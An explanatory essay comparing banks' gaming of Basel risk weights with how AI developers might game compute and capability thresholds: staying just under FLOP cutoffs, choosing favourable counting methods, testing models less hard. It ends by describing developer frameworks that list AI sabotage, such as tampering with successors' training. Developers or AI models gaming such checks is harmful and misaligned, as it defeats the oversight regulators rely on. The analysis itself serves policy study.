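# Would AI compute and capability thresholds be gamed as bank risk weights were?

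## How risk weights and AI thresholds work, and when a firm gains by gaming them

Bank capital rules and newer rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) share a basic design. A regulator picks a quantity it can measure, treats it as a stand-in for risk, and bases a firm's obligations on it. For banks, the quantity is the total of their loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. For AI developers, it is usually the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with the company's revenue or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A firm can try *gaming* either kind of rule, which means lowering the measured quantity without lowering the risk. Banks have done this for decades. AI thresholds date only from 2023, and whether developers will game them depends in part on how much a firm gains under each kind of rule by lowering the measured quantity.

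### Bank capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, mostly deposits and bonds, and partly with shareholders' money, which is roughly its capital. When borrowers default, the losses reduce its capital first, and depositors are in danger only once that has run out. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so banks tend to want less capital than their supervisors want them to have.

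The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974, agrees on international minimum standards that its members then write into their own law. The central one is a ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage, called its risk weight, and adding up the results. *On the Necessity of Five Risk Measures* (Guégan and Tarrant, 2018) lists the weights in the Committee's first accord. Bonds of governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, carried 0%, home mortgages 50% and loans to private companies 100%. A $100 company loan therefore needed $8 of capital, a $100 mortgage needed $4, and a $100 OECD government bond needed none. A bank with one of each would own $300 of assets, report $150 of risk-weighted assets and need $12 of capital, or 4%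 of its total assets.

The weights were coarse, and the coarseness had consequences. A loan to a solid company and a loan to a shaky one both counted at 100%, but the shaky company paid more interest. As Guégan and Tarrant tell it, banks noticed this and came to hold a lot of risky corporate debt and less of the high-quality kind. This is an early case of *regulatory arbitrage*: lawfully restructuring, relabelling or moving an activity so that a rule demands less while the risk stays much the same. (Here the risk went up while the requirement stood still, which comes to the same thing.)

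The Committee has rewritten the accord twice, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. Basel I, in 1988, set the 8% ratio and the fixed weights. Basel II, in 2004, was meant to bring requirements closer to the underlying risks. It widened the use of *internal models*, a bank's own statistical estimates of its risk, which supervisors had first accepted for trading risks in 1996. Basel III, which the Committee drew up after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and completed in 2017, required more and better capital. It also added a leverage ratio that does not use risk weights, and a floor that limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. A 2017 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog describes this as the normal pattern, in which each set of capital rules led to new strategies for gaming it, and those strategies then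 shaped the next set.

### Training compute, capability tiers and revenue cutoffs

The AI models these rules address are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by repeatedly running data through the model. For a language model, the data is text cut into word fragments called tokens. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It does not depend on how fast the chips run.

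The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

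A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta has trained a model of almost exactly this size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the threshold in California's law on frontier models is 10²⁶. The 400-billion-parameter model is at 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

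A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the convention of counting only those active parameters when estimating compute. If just 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active, the estimate for the same 15 trillion tokens would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for developers, accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

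Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best-known case for using training compute. A developer can easily calculate it, and can estimate it before training begins. An outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model. But compute correlates with the model's prediction error (its loss), which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk. None of these links is tight, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and then test those models to decide which safeguards they need.

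Those tests establish whether a model has reached a *capability tier*, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. A tier might begin, for instance, where a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database, 2025) requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and allows them to use several tiers. It identifies large developers by a *revenue cutoff* of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has lighter duties.

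All these thresholds are blunt, and their proponents know it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", since a law has to define whom it covers. Banks and AI developers also both calculate the figures used to regulate them, whether capital ratios or FLOP counts.

### Four responses to a rule

A firm that would rather not bear the full weight of such a rule has four broad options.

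| Response | A bank might | An AI developer might |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk itself | lend to safer borrowers | remove a dangerous ability from the model |
| Stay under the line | stop growing just short of a size cutoff | plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Change the measurement | re-estimate its internal model so that the same loans get lower weights | choose the counting method with the lower answer, or test the model less hard |
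| Move outside the perimeter | shift loans into a company that capital rules do not cover | release the model only where the rule has no force |

The *perimeter* is the boundary between the firms and activities a rule covers and those it does not. The regulator wanted firms to reduce the risk, so only the other three responses can be gaming, and even those are not always gaming. A developer that stays under a compute line by training a weaker model may have lowered the risk as well as the compute. Heim and Koessler base much of their case on the point that, with methods held fixed, less compute generally means a less capable model, which makes the measure hard to cheat. They contrast compute with a benchmark score, which a developer might be able to lower without much change in what the model can do. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues faced a similar problem in interpreting the evidence on Basel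 I, which they reviewed for the Basel Committee. A higher capital ratio could mean that a bank had raised capital or that it had cut lending, and it was weak evidence of safety if the bank had meanwhile moved into riskier assets with the same weight.

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, which comes from an observation the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in the 1970s. In its popular form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A regulator finds that some number rises with risk among firms that had no reason to care about the number. Once money depends on the number, firms look for the cheapest way to change it, which may have little to do with risk. The more such ways there are, the less reliable the measure becomes. There are probably more of them for a test score than for a count of computing operations, although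 the test measures something closer to the danger.

Gaming can be lawful or unlawful. *Avoidance* means arranging one's affairs so that a rule, correctly applied, requires less. *Evasion* means breaking the rule and hiding it. The bank that replaced solid corporate borrowers with shaky ones under Basel I was avoiding the rule, while a bank that books a company loan as a mortgage is evading it. Similarly, a developer that trains at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has avoided the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and one that trains at 2 × 10²⁵ and reports half of it has evaded it. Inspection and fines can deter evasion, but stopping avoidance takes a different rule, because a firm that avoids the current one successfully is in full compliance.

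A cutoff can also fail through *drift*, when technology changes so that the cutoff misses what it was meant to catch, even though nobody is avoiding it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. If the models that worried legislators needed 10²⁵ FLOP when they wrote the law but need a third of that some years later, a cutoff set at 10²⁵ FLOP will miss them. Heim and Koessler call such efficiency gains "natural progress rather than active circumvention". A workable test is to count a model's absence from the regulator's list as drift if its developer would have done the same thing without the rule.

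Correcting for drift requires changing the threshold or what it measures. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's technology department must report every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the state's definitions. Changing a threshold does less to prevent gaming, because a firm that adjusted its conduct to the old threshold can adjust to the new one.

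### A slope and a step

A bank's capital requirement is its required ratio multiplied by its average risk weight and its total assets. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, an average weight of 50% and a required ratio of 10% (supervisors usually want more than the 8% minimum). It needs 10% × 50% × $100 billion = $5 billion of capital. If it can lower the average weight to 40%, it needs only $4 billion, which frees $1 billion. This isn't profit, since the money already belonged to the shareholders, but the bank can now pay it out to them or use it to support another $25 billion of assets at the same 40% average weight.

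The reward for lowering risk weights is proportional to the reduction. Each percentage point off the average weight frees $100 million, whether the bank goes from 90% to 89% or from 31% to 30%. A bank therefore doesn't have to be near a threshold to gain from a small reduction, and it can keep gaining until its weights reach zero. A small improvement in how it classifies its mortgages is worth making this year, and so is another next year. A team of specialists who do nothing else can easily pay for itself.

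According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties all begin at the same threshold, although the developer may argue that its model should not be subject to them. A developer that trims a training run from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives up compute and gains nothing, because every duty still applies. It gains only if it cuts the run to 10²⁵ FLOP or less, which lets it avoid all of the duties.

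Gaming a slope should leave different evidence from gaming a step. When banks game a slope, measured risk falls a little at nearly every bank, and outsiders have trouble telling the gaming from real prudence. When firms game a step, the result is *bunching*, where unusually many firms or products sit just below the cutoff, with a gap just above it. Capability tiers are a series of steps and fall somewhere between the two. More developers will be near a cutoff than if there were only one, but a developer in the middle of a tier still gains nothing from looking slightly less dangerous.

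### When staying below a cutoff pays

The size of that crowd depends on a comparison each developer makes. Let T be the cutoff and C the cost of the duties that apply above it. Let V(x) be what a model trained with x operations is worth to its developer, after paying for the compute but before any cost of complying with the rule. Let x* be the size of run the developer would choose if there were no rule.

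If x* is at or below T, the rule changes nothing. If x* is above T, the developer has two candidates. It can train the model it wanted and bear the duties, which leaves it with V(x*) − C. Or it can shrink the run until the duties vanish. Since value rises with compute all the way up to x*, the best of the exempt runs is the largest, at T exactly, and it is worth V(T). Any size between T and x* is worse than x*, because it costs the same C and yields less. So the developer stays below the line when

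V(x*) − V(T) < C

that is, when the value it gives up is smaller than the cost it escapes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's value rises by $1 billion each time training compute grows tenfold, and that compliance costs $20 million. Shrinking a run from x* to the threshold T then gives up $1 billion × log₁₀(x*/T) of value, which is less than $20 million only if x*/T is below 10^0.02, or about 1.05. So only developers who had planned a run within about 5% above the threshold would gain by shrinking it. For the model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, getting under the EU's threshold would mean giving up about $556 million of value to save $20 million.

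Measuring value per tenfold increase in compute has some empirical basis. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the error by roughly 11%, and 5% less compute raises it by about a quarter of one percent. A developer that trims a run by 5% to stay under the line gets practically the same model, so it has gamed the rule as defined here. The harm is slight, though, because that model hardly differs from others that fall under the line anyway. The developer may not need to trim at all, since the Commission tolerates a 30% error in estimates and a low estimate could put a run planned at 5% above the line below it.

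The 5% figure assumes that the developer planned to stop at x* because of an outside limit, such as a shortage of chips or a launch date, while the last bit of compute was still worth well more than its price. If the developer had instead planned to add compute until another dollar of it brought in only a dollar of value, it would lose almost nothing from the first cuts, and the band would widen to about 38% on the same figures. But such a developer would be spending more than $400 million on compute for this one run. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, at a rental price they call optimistic. The narrower band therefore seems the better guide near the present thresholds.

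A higher compliance cost changes the picture quickly. With value still rising by $1 billion per tenfold increase, the band grows like this:

| Compliance cost C | Largest planned run worth shrinking |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.05 × T |
| $100 million | 1.26 × T |
| $500 million | 3.2 × T |
| $1 billion | 10 × T |

The cost of paperwork and testing alone is unlikely to reach the lower rows, but the cost of delay could. If the duties held back a release by a month, and a month's head start over competitors were worth $500 million, a developer would seriously consider shrinking a run planned at three times the cutoff. Heim and Koessler recommend, for fairness and accuracy, that regulators attach only cheap and provisional requirements to a measure as crude as compute. The inequality gives another reason to keep the requirements cheap, because cheap requirements are not worth gaming.

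The calculation is different for evasion because the developer trains the larger model either way, so the model's value doesn't affect the choice. Evasion pays financially if C exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion of turnover, the maximum is $300 million, so lying to save $20 million would pay, on money alone, only if the chance of a full fine were below one in fifteen.

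The test gives a very different answer if a developer can get the same ability from computation that the rule does not count. Say it trains at T and then recovers a share s of the lost value by some uncounted route, at a cost k. It now stays below the line when

(1 − s) × [V(x*) − V(T)] + k < C

If the route recovers all the lost value (s = 1), the size of the planned run drops out of the condition. Any developer then gains by staying under the threshold as long as the route costs less than compliance, however far above the threshold it had planned to go. In that case, the threshold is about as attractive to game as a risk weight. But s has to be high for gaming to pay off. The developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model would have to recover more than 96% of the lost value, even if the route cost nothing.

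Distillation and inference are two possible ways to gain capability without raising the training compute that regulators count. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the EU's count leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Inference is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, and an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

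An uncounted method makes gaming more attractive only when it adds more value to the small model than to the large one, narrowing the gap between them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the count. But a developer can apply the same improvements to the larger model too. Suppose the improvements make every model as good as one trained with ten times the compute. In the invented example, V(x*) and V(T) then both rise by $1 billion, so the difference between them is unchanged and the developer has no more reason than before to shrink its run to get under the threshold. The threshold now lets through models as good as those that previously needed ten times the compute, which is drift.

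## Banks that measured their own risk

Basel II let the largest banks measure much of their own risk, even though lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold. Economists have since compared the risk banks reported with their actual loan defaults and trading losses. They found that banks often reported too little risk, and that the gap tended to be larger at banks that were short of capital. It is harder to establish how much of this was deliberate, because an honest bank can make some of the same errors.

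### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Under Basel II's *internal ratings-based approach*, a bank first estimates each borrower's *probability of default* (PD), the chance of default within the next year. It works mostly from the borrower's accounts and may add softer judgments, such as how good the management is. It also needs the *loss given default* (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose in a default. The Basel Framework, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, lists two more inputs: the amount the borrower would owe at default and the time left on the loan. Banks on the "foundation" version of the approach estimate only the PD and use standard values for the rest. In the original rules, the standard LGD for an ordinary unsecured loan was 45%. Banks on the "advanced" version estimate the other inputs too.

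A formula turns these numbers into a capital requirement. For each euro lent to a company, it comes to

capital = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × adjustments

The bad-year default rate is the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks cover ordinary, expected losses separately. The bad-year rate itself depends on the PD:

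bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The Basel Committee set R between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies, with higher values for safer companies.

Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million without collateral and puts its PD at 0.38%. The bad-year default rate is then about 8.3%, and 45% × (8.3% − 0.38%) is about 3.6% of the loan. Adjustments for the loan's maturity and a general scaling factor raise the requirement to 5.19%, or €519,000, which is a risk weight of 65%. If the bank had put the PD at 0.49%, the risk weight would have been 73% and the requirement €585,000. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives both requirements, and uses 0.38% because it was the median estimate in its German data. On this loan, a difference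 of about one default per thousand borrowers changes the capital requirement by €66,000. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering the PD slightly saves the most capital on loans that already look safe.

In Germany, a bank that wanted to use its own risk model had to show the supervisor that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. It also had to submit a plan for moving its loans to the model-based approach, one portfolio at a time. Once the supervisor had approved a model, every loan in that portfolio moved over permanently, so the bank could not pick out individual loans. The bank then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Loan officers could override an estimate they thought unreasonable, but if they did so too often, the supervisor might ask for a new model.

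### What German banks reported

Approving all these models took years, and the delay created something close to an experiment. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 chose the internal ratings-based approach when it became available in 2007. During the transition, each could have some loan portfolios under the new approach and others waiting for approval. Those still waiting stayed under the *standardised approach*, which gave nearly all unsecured company loans a fixed risk weight of 100%. The banks reported PDs for both groups, but only the PDs for loans under the new approach affected how much capital they needed.

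Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's credit register, which records lending to individual firms, to study loans of at least €1.5 million. Between 2008 and 2012, the average probability of default (PD) that banks reported under the internal ratings-based approach was 1.76%, but 2.59% of the loans defaulted within a year. For loans still under the standardised approach, the average PD was 2.62% and only 2.17% defaulted. The banks underestimated risk on the loans where a lower PD reduced their capital requirements, and if anything overestimated it on the others. A recession alone would not explain this, because PDs reported under the internal ratings-based approach were too low in each of the five years, which covered both a downturn and a recovery.

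The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan in each group. A PD describes the firm, not the terms of a particular loan, so both banks should arrive at roughly the same number. The reported PD for the same firm in the same year was 22% to 29% lower where it counted towards capital. The comparison also adjusts for any general difference in optimism between banks in a given year.

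This is strong evidence that the approach itself made a difference, though the portfolios that moved first might have differed from the others in some way. The obvious difference should have produced the opposite result, because supervisors approved the best-supported models first, and those models were in fact better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not.

In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) conclude that banks "systematically underreported risk", especially the banks that gained most from doing so. Two earlier drafts, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) and Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), led with the finding that banks' estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the 2015 draft added that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. Neither statement is in the published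 abstract, though the averages above give a gap of 0.83 percentage points, within the earlier range. The claim that banks underreported risk is safer than the claim that the reform increased it, because banks might have made the same loans under the old rules, even if those loans defaulted more often than predicted.

If banks were saving capital on purpose, their errors should be largest where they save the most. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported probability of default. They then calculated the capital that the unsecured part of the loans would have required if the formula had used actual default rates.

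| Reported PD | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than their existing requirement for these loans. About €24 billion of that was for the apparently safest group. (The Basel Framework now rejects most PDs below 0.05%, according to the BIS, but that floor would have done little here, since the average reported PD in the safest group was already 0.06%.)

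The table exaggerates the pattern. It sorts loans by the bank's own estimate, so many estimates that are too low by chance fall into the bottom group. Behn and colleagues avoided most of this problem in another version, which sorted firms by their average PD across banks. Underreporting was still greater for safer firms, but the difference between a firm a quarter of the way up the range and one three-quarters of the way up was only about 7%.

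The comparisons between banks fit the same explanation. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year, and so did banks that earned more of their income from lending. In the best-capitalised quarter of the sample, the error reversed. The result for size fits less well, because larger banks underreported PDs less. Behn and colleagues had no firm prediction about size, and suggest that large banks may have had other ways to lower their capital requirements, such as the LGD estimates in the advanced version.

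The banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs of existing borrowers, which did not change significantly when those borrowers moved to the new approach. The error came mainly from new lending. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think banks may have done something like leaving an unfavourable impression of a new borrower's management out of the file. A supervisor probably would not have noticed that, but would have noticed a bank lowering PDs across a whole portfolio.

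They think the banks knew about the risk mainly because the banks charged for it. Interest rates averaged 8.8% on loans under the internal ratings-based approach and 7.9% on the rest, and the difference persisted for loans to the same firm. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on defaults. The register doesn't record interest rates, and the researchers could infer them from repayments and company accounts for only about 4% of their observations. A bank might also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives, a possibility the 2015 draft raised. Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing the banks of fraud.

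Plosser and Santos found similar behaviour in syndicated loans, where several banks each hold a share of one loan and estimate its risk separately. According to Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's summary in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, banks with little capital relative to their debts tended to lower their capital requirements with risk estimates that had little connection to the loans' prices. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova also cite earlier work by two of the three, which found that the internal ratings-based approach had let banks manipulate risk weights, especially banks short of capital.

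Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found a related response to an accounting rule. Under new rules on loan losses, the amount a German bank had to set aside jumped when its internal rating of a borrower fell below investment grade. Banks that had to adopt the rules gave better ratings to the same borrowers. Because the banks assigned the ratings themselves, they could respond to this threshold without changing their lending.

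### Trading losses as a test

A bank's risk estimates are much easier to test for trading than for lending, because a trading portfolio makes or loses money every day, while loans take years to go bad. The usual estimate is *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, typically 1 in 100. Under the rules in force during the main studies, a bank's capital requirement for trading was usually its ten-day VaR multiplied by at least 3. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million would multiply it by √10 to get a ten-day VaR of about $158 million, and then by 3 to get a requirement of about $474 million.

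A day on which the bank loses more than its VaR is called an *exception*. An accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors count the exceptions, a procedure known as *back-testing*. A bank with up to four is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises and the bank has to show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4 and the bank may lose permission to use the model.

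The penalty is less severe than it looks. Suppose a bank reports only 75% of its true VaR. If its returns follow a normal distribution, it will have about ten exceptions a year, and its multiplier will rise to 4. Four times 75% of its true VaR is three times its true VaR, which is the capital it would have needed if it had reported truthfully. Apart from attracting the supervisor's attention, it has lost nothing, and it has had the use of the capital in the meantime. In a calm year, it might not have that many exceptions. For a bank that is short of capital today, the delay alone could make underreporting worthwhile.

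Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this behaviour at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They used the fact that taking more risk should not give a bank more exceptions. A bank that takes bigger bets should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred, so extra exceptions point to an error in the reported figure.

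When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. The link between lower equity and more exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is expensive.

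But most of the effect came from periods of financial stress. From 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far below the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce, so they seem to have *over*stated their risk in calm years. From 2007 to 2009, the average was 1.52. Models built in good faith also fail in a crisis, and an unexpected crisis could both reduce a bank's capital and make its model fail. Begley and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in a quarter, but these adjustments don't entirely rule out this explanation.

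They therefore turned to the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if its next quarter is normal, so it has good reason to be careful. A bank with four will probably enter the yellow zone and face the extra scrutiny whatever it does, so another exception does it less harm. The incentive to be careful therefore changes abruptly between three exceptions and four, though the quality of the bank's model probably doesn't. In the next quarter, banks on the green side averaged 0.28 exceptions and banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38.

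That is a big jump, but only 24 of the 445 observations were on the yellow side. Exceptions also tend to cluster, because markets that have been turbulent for months often stay turbulent. When Begley and colleagues controlled for the quarter, the bank and its capital, the gap shrank to a little over one exception, which was still larger than chance would easily explain. I would not rely much on its exact size.

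A bank can lower its VaR without breaking any rule, because the rules leave many modelling decisions to the bank. Mariathasan and colleagues collected the published choices of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. Some banks estimated possible losses by replaying past market movements (historical simulation), while others generated a wider range of scenarios at random (Monte Carlo simulation). Reported risk was about 10% higher with Monte Carlo, and about 50% higher when banks used more than the required one year of past data. Outside very volatile periods, the choices that gave lower figures did not lead to frequent exceptions, so back-testing would rarely have penalised them.

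Banks with little equity were less likely to use Monte Carlo or the longer run of data, as one would expect if they wanted to save capital. They were also more likely to calculate a one-day VaR and scale it up to ten days, which fits that motive less well because scaling up went with higher reported risk. The 2026 version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks with a softer simulation method had more actual market risk while reporting less of it. All these methods were lawful, so a bank that picked one to save capital was avoiding the rule rather than evading it.

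### How honest banks can understate risk

If 1,000 securities are equally volatile and a regulator sets capital in proportion to each one's volatility over the past 60 months, some will have low capital requirements only because, by chance, they had an unusually quiet five years. A bank that looks for low requirements will buy those securities, and it will hold too little capital even though every number it reports is correct.

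Maymin and Maymin (2012), in *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk*, work out how large this selection effect is when returns follow a normal distribution. Let σ be the true volatility, s the volatility measured from n observations, and α the fraction of securities with the lowest measurements. Within that fraction,

average s ÷ σ = Kₙ × P(χ²ₙ ≤ q) ÷ α

where χ²ₙ is a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom, q is the value that a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below with probability α, and Kₙ is a constant very close to 1. For 60 observations and the lowest 1%, the answer is 0.76. The ten quietest-looking securities out of 1,000 appear, on average, only about three-quarters as volatile as they are, so a bank that bought them would hold about a quarter too little capital against each.

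More data reduces the error. With five years of daily returns instead of monthly ones, even the 0.1% of securities with the lowest measured volatility show 93% of their true volatility on average. But real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. When Maymin and Maymin included such days in their simulation, a few securities again appeared only about 80% as volatile as they were. In American share prices from 1932 to 2003, they found that the 1% of shares with the lowest volatility over five years were on average 85% more volatile over the next five, while the most volatile 1% became 44% less volatile.

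Maymin and Maymin's calculation shows that a bank choosing assets by measured risk will hold less capital than the regulator intended. Their title claims much more than this. The calculation doesn't show that the bank will be riskier than it would have been with no capital rule, since three-quarters of the intended capital is still much more than none. They also have no data on what banks bought.

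Suppose three banks estimate the probability of default (PD) of a company whose true PD is 1%, and their estimates are 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%. On average they are right. But the bank that estimates 0.7% needs the least capital for the loan and can offer the best terms, so it probably wins the business, and the supervisor sees only its estimate. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may explain some of their findings. It would explain why the errors were concentrated in new loans, and why PDs did not fall when old loans moved to the new approach.

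A selection effect has more trouble explaining the interest rates. A bank that won a customer because it thought the customer safe should have charged less than its rivals, but banks charged more on these loans. The researchers could infer few interest rates, though, so the German study is better evidence that banks understated risk than that they did so deliberately. The distinction matters little to depositors, since the bank is short of capital either way, but it matters more to a supervisor because punishing dishonesty would not correct a selection effect.

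### Compared with fixed weights

The fixed weights that internal models replaced also had large errors. Judging by actual defaults, the four groups of German loans needed between €6.10 and €14.30 of capital per €100, while a fixed weight of 100% requires €8. For the three safer groups, the flat €8 would have been closer to the capital needed than the banks' own figures were. For the riskiest group it would have been far too low, while the banks' figure was nearly right. The flat requirement would also have left banks with their old reason to favour risky borrowers, whereas the internal estimates, though too low, made a bank hold more capital for a borrower it considered riskier.

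Some of the intended benefits also appeared. Banks that adopted the internal ratings-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, mostly to firms with a low probability of default. Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh this extra lending against the thinner capital. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, combined with strong equity requirements.

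A low average risk weight doesn't prove gaming, because a bank that lends mainly to well-established companies should have lower weights than one that lends to struggling ones. When the Basel Committee compared banks' risk weights in 2013, it found that part of the variation reflected real differences in what the banks owned. It also found that modelling choices had a considerable effect, and that estimates varied widely even for the same exposures, as Behn and colleagues noted in their 2015 draft. Comparing whole banks mixes these causes together, so studies that follow one borrower across several banks are more informative.

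Supervisors had approved the German models and were supposed to monitor them, but the errors were hard to see one model at a time. A bank with 200 borrowers and a reported PD of 0.06% should see a default about once every eight years if that figure is right. If the true PD is 0.53%, the actual rate for the safest German group, it should see about one a year. A single default in the first year wouldn't show which figure is right, because the chance of at least one is about 11% even if the reported PD is accurate. Behn and colleagues detected the pattern afterwards by pooling nearly 240,000 observations from 45 banks. AI developers also assess the risks of their own products, but there is no record of the catastrophes their capability tiers are meant to prevent, so no one can check the estimates against past cases.

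## AI developers that test their own models against capability tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company plans to use once a model has them. Each company writes its own tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Banks had less freedom under Basel II, because a supervisor had to approve a bank's model and the Basel Committee wrote the formula that turned the model's estimates into a capital requirement. Even so, the public AI cases don't look much like the German banks, because developers mostly put their models in the higher tier when results were unclear. Developers have been more willing to change what a tier requires.

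### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current in early December. It has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and the upper one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new type. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for instance by tampering with their successors' training. The fourth covers AI that automates research. No threshold covers cybersecurity, although Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its safety work.

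Anthropic's staff assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They normally inform the board afterwards. The board must approve the report only when the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

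OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two tiers, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has further tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Accounts differ on who now does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

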